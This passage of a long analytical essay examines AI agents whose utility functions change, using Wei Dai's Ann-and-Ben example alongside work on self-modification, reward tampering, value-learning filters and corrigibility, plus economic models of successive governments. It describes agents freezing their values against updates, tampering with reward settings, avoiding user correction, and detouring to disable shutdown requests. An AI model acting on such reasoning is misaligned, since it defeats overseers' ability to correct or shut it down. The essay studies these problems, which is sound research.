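The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the agent has acted optimally up to step t and is considering a successor that would make a mistake, judged by u₁, after some possible percept. The original policy would do better after that percept and at least as well after every other one. Since the agent gives every percept a probability above zero, the successor has a lower expected score, and an optimal agent won't choose it. The successor it chooses therefore acts optimally at step t + 1, where the same reasoning applies. The same kind of argument shows that a frozen successor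 does at least as well as an updating one, but there a tie is possible, while here the faulty successor does strictly worse.

The theorem allows the agent to make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. It also covers only situations that arise, so a successor might have terrible plans for positions the agent will never reach. It doesn't stop a realistic chess player from hacking the chess program to report wins that never happened, because that would change the rewards u₁ counts but not u₁ itself.

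In 2012, Anja Heinisch's *Universal agents and utility functions* sorted agents in a similar way, into three types. She preferred the type that scores each step by the utility function it will have at that step, and she invited readers to find flaws in it. One replied that such an agent would give itself a utility function that is easy to satisfy. Another proposed a fourth type, the same as the realistic agent, which judges by its current utility function while knowing that it will choose its later actions by a different one.

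A small game from the same discussion shows the value of foresight when the utility function is going to change anyway. The agent sends A or B, then sends A or B again. Its present function assigns 10 to AA, 1 to BB, 0 to BA and −1 to AB. Between the two choices, a program will swap the values of AA and AB. An ignorant agent sends A first because it expects to send A again. After the swap it prefers AB, so it sends B and gets −1 by its original function. A realistic agent sends B first because it knows its later self will choose BB over BA, and it gets 1. It would get 10 if it could block the program, so it would give up as much as 9 to do so. The sophisticated planner in Ann's world offers up to 25 units to become frozen for the same reason.

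### Rocks, diamonds and a function that others can change

In the 2016 model, only the agent can change its utility function. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021), other people can change it too, which brings the model closer to an agent whose function changes whenever someone is born. The paper uses "reward function" for the function that scores each state of the world.

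Their example is a small grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The reward function has one setting for rocks and one for diamonds, each either +1 or −1. At every step, the reward is

(diamond setting × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock setting × rocks in the goal area).

The designers want diamonds, but by mistake the agent starts with two settings that reward rocks. If it passes the square where the user is standing, both settings change to the correct values. It can also flip a setting itself by standing on another square.

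An agent that simply maximises the reward it will receive is similar to the hedonistic agent. It flips the settings until both are +1 and then collects everything. To avoid this, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007 that an agent should evaluate its possible futures by its current function. But such an agent can still contradict itself. It might spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area, pass the user, and then push them all out again to make room for diamonds.

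The 2021 paper distinguishes two ways for the agent to deal with this. A TI-considering agent (TI stands for time inconsistency) is the same as the realistic agent, and plans around the changes in its function. In the grid, it avoids the user and both settings, and gathers rocks permanently. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it would choose all its later acts by its current function. It doesn't avoid the user, so it ends up with the correct settings and gathers diamonds. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had used the same idea in 2016 for agents that people can safely interrupt. Everitt and colleagues think the choice between the two depends on whether it is more important to protect the function from accidents or to let the user correct it.

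They then ask when a TI-considering agent's only motive regarding its later function is to preserve the present one. They draw a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it can directly affect. The agent has a reason to influence its later function only if some path of arrows leads from that function to something the agent values now. One such path goes through its later acts. Three assumptions rule out the others:

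- The function is private: it has no direct effect on the world, and can change things only through what the agent does.
- It is uninformative: knowing it does not help anyone predict what will happen next in the world.
- It is state-based: the agent values states of the world, and doesn't value having one function or another for its own sake.

"Preserve" here allows the utility function to change, as long as any policy that is best by the later function is also best by the present one. For example, every score could be doubled, which Lattimore and Hutter's condition also allowed.

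Each assumption can fail for an agent that serves people. If Ann's neighbours could read the program and would sabotage a machine that excluded their future children, the list would not be private, and the agent would have a reason to leave it open. If the agent could learn something useful from people's reactions to a change in the list, it might make the change just to see them. The 2021 paper gives this example for reward functions in general. The state-based assumption fails if Ann would rather have a machine that treats everyone alike, whatever she gets from it. When all three assumptions hold, an agent that judges by today's list and foresees the shift wants its later self to keep serving the people on that list.

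If the agent couldn't change its own code but could prevent Ben's birth, it could achieve the same result. The list in period 1 would still contain only Ann, who would get her 50 units in each period, for a total welfare of 14.14. In the diagram, preventing the birth and rewriting the program are two starting points for the same path. Dai introduced the rule to stop the agent from replacing one population with another. It does protect living people from replacement, but it also has the awkward result of giving the agent a reason to prevent new people from being born.

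### Four verdicts on Ann and Ben

Whether the agent in Ann and Ben's world freezes its list in period 0 depends on how its designer built it to value the future.

| How the agent scores the future in period 0 | Expected score if it keeps updating | Expected score if it freezes | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| By today's list, foreseeing the shift (realistic) | 12.25 | 14.14 | Freezes |
| By today's list, ignoring the shift (ignorant) | 14.14 | 14.14 | Indifferent |
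| Each period by the people then alive | 17.32 | 14.14 | Keeps updating |
| By whatever function it will have (hedonistic) | 17.32 | 14.14 | Installs the function that scores highest |

The realistic agent behaves as Dai predicted. His definition also supports this reading, because U′ counts only the people who exist when a decision is made, and the agent decides to rewrite its values in period 0, when only Ann exists.

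The ignorant agent plans as the naive planner does, so it sees nothing to gain by freezing the list. But its indifference doesn't reliably protect Ben, because the agent wouldn't object if a coin toss led it to freeze the list or to install a function that counts neither Ann nor Ben.

Mitchell_Porter's objection fits the agent that scores each period by the people alive in that period. This agent maximises the sum of Ann's welfare in period 0 and Ann's and Ben's welfare in period 1. It therefore gives 33.3 units to Ann in period 0 and 33.3 to each of them in period 1, for a total of 3 × √33.3 = 17.32. Freezing would leave Ben with nothing and reduce the total to 14.14. So this agent refuses to rewrite itself, and it would be badly programmed if it did.

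But the agent is no longer indifferent to people who don't exist yet. In period 0, before Ben is born, it already sets aside 33.3 units for him, which an agent that counted only presently living people would not do. If welfare is what matters, adding up the welfare of whoever is alive in each period gives the total welfare, from now on, of everyone who will ever live. Dai's original function U did the same, and it led to the problem he wanted to solve.

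That problem returns in Ann's world if the agent can decide how many people are born. With n newcomers in period 1, the resources are split into n + 2 equal shares, and the highest possible total is 10 × √(n + 2). This is 17.32 with one newcomer and 30 with seven. With seven, Ann gets about 11 units in each period, and her own total falls to 6.67, less than half of what a frozen agent would give her. The agent also has no objection in principle to getting rid of her altogether if satisfying her takes too many resources.

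Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, find the same pattern when one person's preferences change. In their example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He values this at −100 at first, but once it has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he values each further showing at 100. If the system scores each moment by Bob's preferences at that moment, it converts him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead, because the later gains soon outweigh the initial loss. If it scores everything by his initial preferences, it leaves him alone. But if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, it tries to keep him one, which Carroll and colleagues call "lock-in". Something similar happens to Ben under the frozen agent, which fixes who counts before he can have any say.

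Heinisch considered another standard, by which the agent judges everything in hindsight, using the last utility function it will have. In Ann and Ben's world this also gives 17.32, because both are alive at the end. But if Ann were going to die before period 1, the agent would give her nothing and save all 100 units for Ben. It would neglect the only living person for the sake of someone who does not exist yet, which is nearly the opposite of the original idea.

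The hedonistic agent chooses neither 17.32 nor 14.14. It judges each possible change by the utility function it is about to install, whereas the agent that scores each period by the people then alive keeps using that score even when it considers replacing its program. By the hedonistic agent's test, a function that gives every future a million is better than one that counts Ann, or Ann and Ben, and after installing it the agent has no reason to feed either of them. If "current utility function" meant the function about to be installed, Dai's prediction would be wrong, but the change would leave the agent with no reason to keep serving the living.

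### Keeping the rule or keeping the ranking

Theorem 16 seems to contradict Dai. It shows that a realistic agent won't change its utility function in any way that matters, but Dai's agent is realistic in this sense and changes its function at once.

The explanation is that Everitt and colleagues define "no self-modification" as choosing uₜ₊₁ = uₜ, which assumes that the function stays the same unless the agent acts to change it. An updating agent's function changes without any action. In period 0 the agent scores futures by Ann's welfare alone, and if nobody touches the program, it will score them in period 1 by Ann's and Ben's. In the model, leaving the program untouched therefore amounts to choosing a new utility function, which is a bad choice by the current one. The agent can make the period-1 function equal to the period-0 function only by freezing its list. Read this way, Theorem 16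 implies that the agent will rewrite its code.

The agent might preserve its rule, "count whoever is alive", or its ranking, the order in which it now places the possible futures. For most agents, preserving one preserves the other. A machine built to maximise the number of paperclips has the same rule and the same ranking every day, and protects both by leaving its program alone. An updating agent can't keep both, because a birth changes the ranking that its rule produces. To keep its present ranking, it has to give up the rule. The usual argument that agents protect their goals, which Steve Omohundro made in 2008, is about the ranking, because an agent can judge futures as better or worse only by some ranking, and the one it has is today's.

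The same theorem also supports Mitchell_Porter if we describe the agent differently. A utility function in the 2016 model can be any function of the history, and the history can include who is alive. We could therefore write a single function that scores each step by the welfare, at that step, of whoever is then alive. This function never changes, so by Theorem 16 a realistic agent would keep it. This is the agent that expects 17.32 and saves 33.3 units for Ben before he is born.

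Both descriptions use the words "count whoever is alive", and in period 1 both agents would divide the remaining units equally between Ann and Ben. But in period 0, before Ben exists, Dai's agent gives him no weight and Mitchell_Porter's gives him full weight. Dai and Mitchell_Porter have different agents in mind, and each is right about his own, so their disagreement isn't really about whether rational agents protect their utility functions.

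We can't choose between the two agents by mathematics alone. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about changing preferences. Adding the preferences to the description of the world doesn't settle which of them should be used to judge what happens. Similarly, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, describes the results on self-modification, including the 2016 theorems, as conditional on assumptions about, for example, whether utility is preserved, and for an updating agent that assumption determines the answer.

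### Why a learner might stop learning

Some designers would like an agent to start out unsure what people want and learn this over time. In the 2016 paper, Everitt and colleagues warn that if this learning works by changing the agent's utility function, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. They credit the point to Nate Soares.

Suppose that Ann likes either apples or pears, and the agent thinks it 60% likely that she likes apples. Tomorrow it will find out which, and then it will give her one fruit. Today's function gives apples 0.6 and pears 0.4. Tomorrow's will give 1 to the fruit she likes and 0 to the other. If the agent lets its function change, Ann will get apples with probability 0.6 and pears with probability 0.4, so by today's function the expected score is

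0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

If the agent freezes today's function, it will give Ann apples whatever it learns and score 0.6. It therefore freezes the function, and runs a 40% risk of giving her the wrong fruit when it could have had no risk.

The designer can fix this for a learner by giving it one unchanging utility function, which scores 1 if Ann gets the fruit she likes and 0 otherwise, and putting the uncertainty into its beliefs about Ann. Learning then has an expected score of 1, compared with 0.6 for refusing to learn. The 2021 paper calls this direct learning. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, a direct learner that trusts the user's correction goes to the user as soon as it can. It may even be too eager, since Everitt and colleagues worry that an agent intent on learning what people want might interrogate them by force.

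The remedy doesn't work for an updating agent. When the learner discovers that Ann likes pears, it learns more about the target it already had. The agent in Ann's world learns nothing about its target when Ben is born. It may have known for years that he was coming, and it gave him no weight because he didn't exist, not because it was unsure whether he mattered. For his birth to count as evidence, the designer would have to give the agent a fixed target that already included him, such as the welfare of everyone who will ever live. The agent would then have no reason to freeze its list, but it would no longer count only the living.

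### Filtering changes and accepting them

Two later lines of work start from the idea that an agent judges a change by its present utility function. One uses this idea to prevent changes, and the other tries to build agents that accept changes that score worse under their present function.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turns the idea into a working procedure for agents that learn by trial and error. The agent treats each surprising observation as a proposed modification. It forecasts how it would behave with and without training on the observation, and scores both forecasts by its present estimate of what is valuable. It keeps the observation only if training on it would not lower the score.

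Opryshko and colleagues tested this on a version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid with a switch that changes the reward for a rock from −1 to +10, although the designers still want diamonds. An ordinary learner exploited the switch. The filtered learner, which had first practised on a grid without the switch, did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. They also prove that if the agent's estimate of a policy's true value is never off by more than ε, its comparison of two policies is off by at most 2ε, so it will reject any observation that would make it worse by more than 2ε.

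An updating agent with this filter would never add Ben to its list. Training itself to count him would lower its expected score, measured by today's function, from 14.14 to 12.25 at best, so it would discard the news that he now counts. Its list would end up frozen even though it never decided to rewrite its program. The guarantee is useful when the present function is right, or nearly so, and the proposed change is a mistake. The agent can't use it to find out whether leaving out Ben is a mistake, because the filter gives him no weight in period 0.

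Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts from the opposite concern, that an agent with a faulty goal will resist correction. He assumes that agents are realistic, meaning each foresees that if its goal changes, it will pursue the new one. He also assumes that goals are "basic", meaning they place no value on which goal the agent has. This second assumption is much like the state-based assumption of the 2021 paper.

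In Hudson's example, an agent on its way to a target has to cross a square that may trigger a shutdown request. A button elsewhere disables such requests. By default, the agent goes straight to the target and refuses any request. If the designer forbids refusals, it makes a detour to press the button. If the designer rewards it for accepting requests, it goes back to trigger more.

The updating agent in Ann's world has a similar workaround. If its designer only forbids it to rewrite itself, it can still give goods to Ann before Ben arrives, as the sophisticated planner did.

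Hudson's solution lets the agent refuse changes at no cost, and then pays it as if it had refused even when it accepts. Let G be the original goal and Q(a, refuse) the value, by G, of doing a and refusing any change. The new goal gives the agent, for each act, a reward of

Q(a, refuse) + δ if it accepts changes,

and Q(a, refuse) if it does not, where δ is a small positive bonus. Since the first part is the same either way, the agent picks the act that would be best if its goal were safe, and accepts the change for the sake of the bonus. It also looks no further than this immediate reward, so it has no stake in what its later self will want. Hudson proves that, for any basic goal and under a technical condition, the agent performs as well by G as before, up to the point at which someone asks for a change.

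This produces the same outcome as naive planning when applied to Ann and Ben, with each birth treated as a request to change the list. The agent saves for Ann as if the list would never change, then accepts Ben. Unlike the naive planner, it can do this without being mistaken about anything, even if it knows that Ben will share what it has saved.

The drawback is that the agent no longer pursues Ann's welfare in the ordinary sense, since it knowingly passes over acts that would be better for her. Hudson also points out a gap in the protection. The agent avoids interfering with changes because it would have to give something up to interfere, but not to refuse. If it could prevent Ben's birth without giving anything up, it would have no reason either way.

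## When the change gains nothing

In Ann and Ben's world, an agent that judges by today's list and foresees the shift freezes that list, because Ann then gets 14.14 instead of 12.25. In other circumstances, the agent would gain less from freezing it, or nothing. Freezing can even do worse than updating, judged by today's list, if rewriting uses up resources or is risky, or if Ann minds what sort of program the agent runs.

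### When newcomers make no difference

The two programs tie if nobody is born within the agent's horizon. The period-1 list then contains only Ann, whichever program the agent has, and she gets 50 units in each period.

If Ben's birth is possible but not certain, the gain depends on how likely it is. Let p be the probability that he is born, and x the number of units Ann gets in period 0. In period 1 she will get everything that remains if there is no Ben, and half of it if there is. Her expected total is therefore

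√x + (1 − p) × √(100 − x) + p × √((100 − x)/2),

which simplifies to √x + k × √(100 − x), with k = 1 − p + p/√2, or about 1 − 0.293p.

The best x leaves k² times as much for period 1 as Ann gets in period 0, and it brings her total to 10 × √(1 + k²). A frozen agent with m units reaches √(2m), so it needs only 50 × (1 + k²) units to match this. The most the updating agent would give up to become frozen is the rest of its 100 units:

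50 × (1 − k²).

| Probability of Ben's birth | k | Units the agent would give up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.971 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.854 | 13.6 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 25 |

If the agent would lose nothing by rewriting its values, any chance of a birth is reason enough to do it. If it would lose 5 units, it would leave its program alone unless p were above about 0.18. The value of the rewrite also depends on how many people might arrive. A one-in-ten chance that nine people will arrive together makes it worth 6.6 units. *A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt in a Democracy* (Alesina and Tabellini, 1987) describes a model with a similar pattern, in which governments that might lose the next election run up debt to influence their successors. They borrow more when they are more likely to be replaced and when the two sides disagree more.

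Uncertainty about whether Ben will be born makes the rewrite less valuable, but the agent is still inconsistent, because it does more than respond to news. In period 0 it could write a plan with instructions for both cases. As the lecture slides *Procrastination Talk* (2014) point out, new information can't change a time-consistent planner's ranking of such plans. The updating agent's ranking does change, because in period 0 it prefers the plan that gives Ann everything even if Ben is born, and once he is born it rejects that plan.

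The gain also disappears if newcomers and present people don't compete. A lighthouse guides Ben's ship without dimming for Ann's, so both successors would build the same one. However, it isn't enough that Ben's arrival leaves Ann no worse off. Suppose he brings 50 units of his own to the common stock in period 1. The sophisticated updating agent can now give Ann all 100 of the original units in period 0 and half of Ben's 50 in period 1, for a total of 10 + 5 = 15. That is more than the 14.14 she would have had without him. But a frozen agent would take all of Ben's units for her and give her 75 in each period, for 17.32. The updating agent would give up as much as 37.5 units to become frozen, which is more than when Ben arrived with nothing. (If Ben refused to contribute unless he was fed, the frozen agent would feed him, though only as much as paid off for Ann.)

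The test is still whether the two successors would choose differently, and it also applies to ordinary self-control. In Laibson (2015), *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, a person has to do an unpleasant task and pays a penalty for each day of delay. If the penalty is high enough, they will do the task at the first opportunity even without a deadline, so they would not pay even the smallest price for one.

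### Trusts and prevented births

Self-modification also adds nothing if the agent can get the same result another way. In period 0 it could give Ann 50 units and put the other 50 into a trust that only she can draw on. When Ben arrives, the agent will want to share the second 50 with him but won't be able to. Ann's total is 14.14, and rewriting the program as well would not raise it. If setting up the trust uses up 3 units, the agent will give up at most 3 for a rewrite, though it would have given up 25 without the trust. Pension laws can work in much the same way. Gonzalez, Lazkano and Smulders (2018) argue in *Intergenerational altruism with future bias* that governments have reason to pass them because their successors will care less than they do about the old age of today's young people.

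A trust must withstand a later agent that has a motive to break into it or to talk Ann into sharing. It is also less flexible than a frozen agent. Suppose Ann has a sister, and one of the two will fall ill in period 1, but nobody knows which. The frozen agent can wait and spend the whole reserve on the one who needs it. A trust divided in advance gives her half, the same as she would have got if the agent had shared with a newcomer. Better drafting could fix this, but only for events that the agent has thought of and the trustees can verify. A trust can also hold only goods that already exist. The most valuable thing a capable machine has to offer may be its own future work, which it can't reserve for Ann without binding itself in some way.

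By the period-0 standard, preventing Ben's birth is exactly as good as freezing, so the agent would choose whichever meant giving up less. It would give up as much as 25 units to make sure that Ben was never born, and about 13 to reduce the probability of his birth from 1 to 0.5.

This ugly motive comes from the agent's future generosity. If the agent were going to ignore Ben after he was born, it would have no reason to prevent his birth. The better it is going to treat newcomers, the more it gains by keeping them from existing. However good Ben's life would be, that doesn't count against preventing his birth, because the agent doesn't count him in period 0. If Ann longs for a child, her disappointment does count. Only forbidding the agent to rewrite itself would leave this motive intact. Freezing removes the motive in this example, but a frozen agent would have no objection on Ben's behalf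 to starving him after his birth. An updating agent might have prevented his birth, but once he is born it protects him as carefully as it protects Ann.

Spending early instead of freezing would raise Ann's total only from the naive agent's 12.07 to 12.25, less than a tenth of the improvement that freezing would bring. *Why a Stubborn Conservative would Run a Deficit* (Persson and Svensson, 1989) describes a government in a similar position. It wants low public spending and knows that its successor will want more. Spending ends up between the levels that the two would choose if each were always in power. If the first government is stubborn enough, it borrows more than it otherwise would, to leave its successor less to spend. Borrowing can limit what the first government sees as damage, but a trust or a rewrite would prevent that damage altogether.

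### Failed rewrites and mistaken lists

The agent might avoid a rewrite that would be worthwhile if it worked, because it might fail. Suppose that with probability q the rewritten program is useless in period 1 and gives Ann nothing. Her best expected total is then 10 × √(1 + (1 − q)²). If Ben is certain to be born, this equals the updating agent's 12.25 when 1 − q = 1/√2, so the agent would accept a chance of failure of up to 29%. If Ben will be born with probability p, the limit is 0.293p, or about 3% when p is 0.1.

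A program that did nothing for Ann would be a fairly mild failure, though. If a faulty successor made her life so bad that her period-1 welfare was −100, the agent would refuse the change whenever the risk of that failure was above about 1.8%, even if Ben were certain to arrive.

Errors can also build up if the agent goes on rewriting itself. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, extend the 2016 model of Everitt and colleagues to agents that make mistakes. One of these agents may choose an option whose expected value falls short of the best by up to ε. This tolerance looks harmless, but the agent discounts the future, so a large loss far ahead looks small today. With a discount factor γ, it may accept a successor that will lose as much as

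ε/γᵗ⁻¹

at step t, up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). If ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9, the possible loss is about 0.1 by step 23 and 1 by step 45. By step 67 it has reached 10, which is everything there is.

An agent that calculates perfectly from slightly wrong information is much safer. If it always finds the best option by its own function, but that function is off by up to ε at each step, it can lose at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With the same numbers this is 0.2, however long the agent runs. The agent sees no reason to make its function worse, so the error doesn't grow. These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't expect every imperfect agent to do so badly. For an updating agent, the danger comes mostly from remaining able to rewrite itself repeatedly. If it made one change, checked it carefully and then gave up the ability, the errors couldn't compound.

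People also refuse commitments that would help them, and Laibson has tried to explain why commitments are so rare in ordinary life. In his main example, a person has a task that takes an hour, and that hour is worth between $0 and $40 to them, depending on the day. Each day of delay costs $5. The person gives future costs only 70% of the weight of present ones, so they tend to put the task off, and they know they do. They still prefer not to set a deadline, even a free one, because it might fall on a day when their time is especially valuable. In most of the cases he considers, a $5 fee removes the demand for a deadline. People who underestimate their own impatience want deadlines even less.

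An agent with frozen values can still respond to events, so the loss of flexibility that matters so much in Laibson's example would count against a trust but not against a rewrite. The direct price counts against both.

The agent might also freeze the wrong list. Suppose that in period 0 Dan is alive on a ship that everyone believes has sunk. The agent lists the living, leaves him out, and freezes the list. For simplicity, suppose it distributes all 100 units in period 1, by which time Dan has come home and Ben has been born. The agent gives everything to Ann, for a welfare of 10. An updating agent would have given each of the three a third, so Ann and Dan, who were both alive in period 0, would have had a welfare of 5.77 each, or 11.55 in total. The change was justified by the welfare of those alive in period 0, and they would have had more of it if the agent had left its values alone.

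The agent could avoid this by writing "everyone who was in fact alive at T₀" instead of a list of names. Dan's return would then be evidence that he had counted all along, and he and Ann would get 50 units each, for a total of 14.14. The agent needs to take the same care over who counts as a person. Wei Dai's original formula sums over people in the sense of "morally relevant agents", and a machine might be unsure whether an infant or a dolphin is one. It can fix the date and still correct its answer to that question later, as long as it doesn't also fix its current guess.

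### When Ann cares about Ben

Some readers of Dai's post were reassured by present people's concern for those who will come after them. If Ann wants Ben to do well, there may seem to be nothing left for the earlier and later agents to disagree about. A little algebra shows that this is usually wrong. (The derivation is the reference's own.)

Let A be Ann's own welfare and B be Ben's. Suppose Ann gives his welfare a times the weight she gives hers, so that her utility is A + aB. In period 0 the agent counts only Ann, and it weighs Ann's welfare to Ben's as 1 to a. In period 1 it counts Ben as well. If he cares only about himself, his utility is B, and the agent now maximises

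(A + aB) + B = A + (1 + a)B.

Ann weighs herself and Ben as 1 to a, but the later agent weighs them as 1 to 1 + a. These ratios differ for every value of a. Even if Ann loves Ben exactly as much as herself, the later agent will give him twice the weight she would.

Ben may also care about Ann. If he gives her welfare a weight of b, his utility is B + bA, and the period-1 agent maximises

(1 + b)A + (1 + a)B.

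The two agents agree about every choice only if (1 + a)/(1 + b) = a. Multiplying out gives 1 + a = a + ab, so

ab = 1.

When ab = 1, Ben's utility is b times Ann's, so the two of them rank all possible futures in the same order. This happens, for example, if Ann gives Ben twice the weight she gives herself and he gives her half the weight he gives himself. Concern for others removes the conflict only if it removes every disagreement between Ann and Ben, and then it makes no difference which of them the agent counts.

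Concern that falls short of this still weakens the agent's motive to freeze its values. The table shows how much the agent would give up to freeze them, measured in Ann's utility, which includes her concern for Ben.

| Ann's concern for Ben (a) | Ben's concern for Ann (b) | Earlier agent, Ann to Ben | Later agent, Ann to Ben | Units it would give up to freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 0 | 1 to 1 | 25 |
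| 0.067 | 0 | 1 to 0.067 | 1 to 1.067 | 23.3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 to 0.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 13.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 6.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 to 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 0 |

In the fourth row, which is the oddest, Ann loves Ben as herself, so a frozen agent gives her 33.3 units in each period and gives him 33.3. An updating agent would give Ben four times as much as Ann in period 1, because with these welfare functions the goods divide in proportion to the squares of the weights. It foresees this and gives her 35.7 units in period 0, then gives her 12.9 and him 51.4 in period 1. Freezing is hardly sinister here, since it gives Ann the equal treatment she wanted.

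The figure of 0.067 comes from Eden's *The Irrelevance of Intergenerational Altruism for Social Discounting* (2024), where it measures how much parents care about a child's lifetime consumption relative to their own. It is based on estimates from how many children people choose to have and what children cost. Eden admits that it may seem low. It would reduce the loss from freezing only from 25 units to 23.3. People probably care less about strangers in the distant future than about their own children. In *Social discounting outpredicts temporal discounting in intergenerational judgment*, Law, Amormino and colleagues note that research suggests people are less concerned about the well-being of future humans.

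Double counting may seem to be the cause. Once Ben is born, his welfare enters the total twice, through his own utility and through Ann's. Eden gives a two-generation example in which the child's weight rises in this way, and describes a dispute about whether it should. Ronald Dworkin, Paul Milgrom and Itai Sher have argued for leaving people's concern for others, especially moral concern, out of such totals. Debraj Ray replies that parents take real pleasure in their children's happiness, and that this is as much a part of their welfare as any other pleasure.

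But removing the double counting doesn't remove the conflict. If the agent ignores everyone's concern for others, it weighs Ann to Ben as 1 to 0 in period 0 and as 1 to 1 in period 1. This is the original conflict, and the loss is again 25 units. Double counting explains why the later agent favours Ben over Ann when a is 1. The conflict itself arises because Ben's own utility joins the total when he is born, whether or not the total already included Ann's concern for him.

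Eden's main result shows how the extra weight can even out. If we include Ann's mother, who cares about Ann as much as Ann cares about Ben, then Ann and Ben each get extra weight from a parent's concern, and their weights are equal. In general, if population growth is constant and the total includes all past and future generations, concern for descendants makes almost no difference to how generations compare. But this requires counting the dead and the unborn at every date, and an updating agent counts neither. In period 0, when Ann and her mother are alive, it would give Ann and Ben weights in the ratio 1 + a to a, so it would still change its mind when Ben was born.

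Much the same condition applies to successive governments that represent only living people. In Gonzalez, Lazkano and Smulders (2017), *Future-biased intergenerational altruism*, these governments agree with one another only if the weight people give their parents, multiplied by the weight they give their children, equals 1.

wedrifid's point survives as a defence of the frozen agent, but it doesn't show that an updating agent would have no reason to freeze.

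### When people object to a fixed list

The anonymous commenter under Wei Dai's post thought the agent might fix its list if that best satisfied the people on it. The commenter added that the agent probably wouldn't do this, provided it went by what people would want if they were smarter and closer to the people they wished to be.

Whether this helps depends on what people want. Ann may want Ben to be well fed, or to have a say in decisions about his own life. These are preferences about outcomes, and a frozen agent can satisfy them as well as any other agent. If Ann wants Ben to get his way in everything that concerns him, the frozen agent will give him his way because Ann wants it. She may even want exactly the future that the updating agent would bring about. The two successors would then act alike, so the change would neither gain nor lose anything.

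Ann may instead object to the frozen agent's values. Two machines might behave identically forever, though one counts Ben for his own sake and the other looks after him only because Ann asked it to. If she doesn't care which one runs the world, she cares only about outcomes. If she would give something up to have the first, she has a preference about the machine's values, and the second can't satisfy it however well it treats Ben. Parents can feel this way about a guardian who treats their child impeccably but doesn't care about the child.

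A preference of this kind can make freezing a net loss. In the original example, where Ann is otherwise selfish, the change raises her total from 12.25 to 14.14, a gain of about 1.9. If living under a machine that will never count Ben is worse for her by more than 1.9, the agent should keep updating. The state-based assumption of the 2021 paper fails in this case. Tětek and colleagues similarly assume that the utility function in their own model does not reward or punish self-modification as such.

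The objection needn't be strong if newcomers are few. When only one person in a hundred is new in period 1, freezing is worth 0.035 to each person like Ann, so even a mild dislike of a closed list would stop it. Over two centuries, when almost everyone is a newcomer, the dislike would have to be much stronger. The agent would also have to count preferences. If it counts only happiness, Ann's objection matters only to the extent that it makes her unhappy, and the agent could avoid that by freezing the list without telling her.

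## Governments that count only living generations

Economists have studied a problem very close to the updating agent's. They model a long series of governments, each of which holds power for one period and serves the people alive then. No government can rewrite its successor's values. But each foresees that its successor will serve people whom the current government does not count, and some can pass laws that restrict what the successor does.

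In these overlapping-generations models, each period a new generation is born, the oldest dies, and everyone else grows one period older. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) suggests picturing a photograph of such an economy. It would show a worker in their twenties with no savings, a forty-year-old putting money aside and a retiree living off past savings, all making decisions at the same moment. A model with a single household that lives forever can't represent people at different stages of life, so it can't be used to study pensions.

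In the simplest version, people live for two periods, youth and old age. Generation 5 is born in period 5, when generation 4 is old, and is still alive in period 6, when generation 6 is born. A government that counts only living people therefore counts generations 4 and 5 in period 5, and generations 5 and 6 in period 6.

### One generation arrives and another leaves

Gonzalez and colleagues published their model of such governments in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2018, after several drafts. Gonzalez, Lazkano and Smulders (2015), in *Future-biased government*, write the aim of the government in period t as

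vₜ = uₜ₋₁ + a × uₜ.

Here uₜ is the lifetime utility of the generation born in period t, so uₜ₋₁ is the utility of the old and uₜ is the utility of the young. The political weight of the young relative to the old is a > 0. One can think of the formula as the result of an election in which two parties compete for the votes of both groups.

Suppose first that people care only about their own consumption. The generation born in period t + 1 then has no place in vₜ, either directly or through anyone else's concern. The next government maximises

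vₜ₊₁ = uₜ + a × uₜ₊₁,

and gives that generation a weight of a. It has also dropped the previous old, but only the birth causes a conflict, as in Ann and Ben's case.

Each unit of capital produces A units of output and lasts into the next period, so a government that inherits k units has (A + 1) × k to divide between the old, the young and its successor. It controls taxes and investment only in its own period.

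A constructed example that follows these equations shows what the government will do. In it, A is 5, the government inherits one unit of capital, and the young and old have equal political weight. Welfare in each period is −1/c, where c is consumption. The government has 6 units to divide.

If the government could also dictate the next period, it would act as a frozen agent would, giving the old and the young 2.49 units each and saving the remaining 1.02. Next period that capital would yield 6.10 units, and the government would give all of it to today's young, who would by then be old. The new generation would get nothing, and no capital would be left.

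Its successor will not agree to this, because the successor also counts the new generation. So each government has to choose its best plan given what the later ones will do. In the equilibrium that Gonzalez and colleagues study, all governments follow the same rule and none gains by departing from it. For every unit of capital it inherits, each government in the example gives 2.25 units to the old, gives 2.25 to the young and saves 1.5. It knows that today's young will receive only 2.25 of the 6 units that each saved unit will make available, because its successor will give 2.25 to the newcomers and invest the rest.

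The government nevertheless saves nearly 50% more than it would if it could dictate the next period. It leaves a larger total so that enough reaches the people it cares about. The updating agent did the same in the version of Ann's case with this welfare function. With square-root welfare, that agent did the opposite, as did Persson and Svensson's stubborn conservative government.

Gonzalez and colleagues call the underlying pattern future bias. Someone with present bias spends today and intends to save tomorrow, but spends again when tomorrow comes. A future-biased government saves today and wants its successor to spend, but the successor saves too. In the version where people care about their descendants, the weights on total consumption in successive periods are

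1, βδ, βδ², βδ³, …

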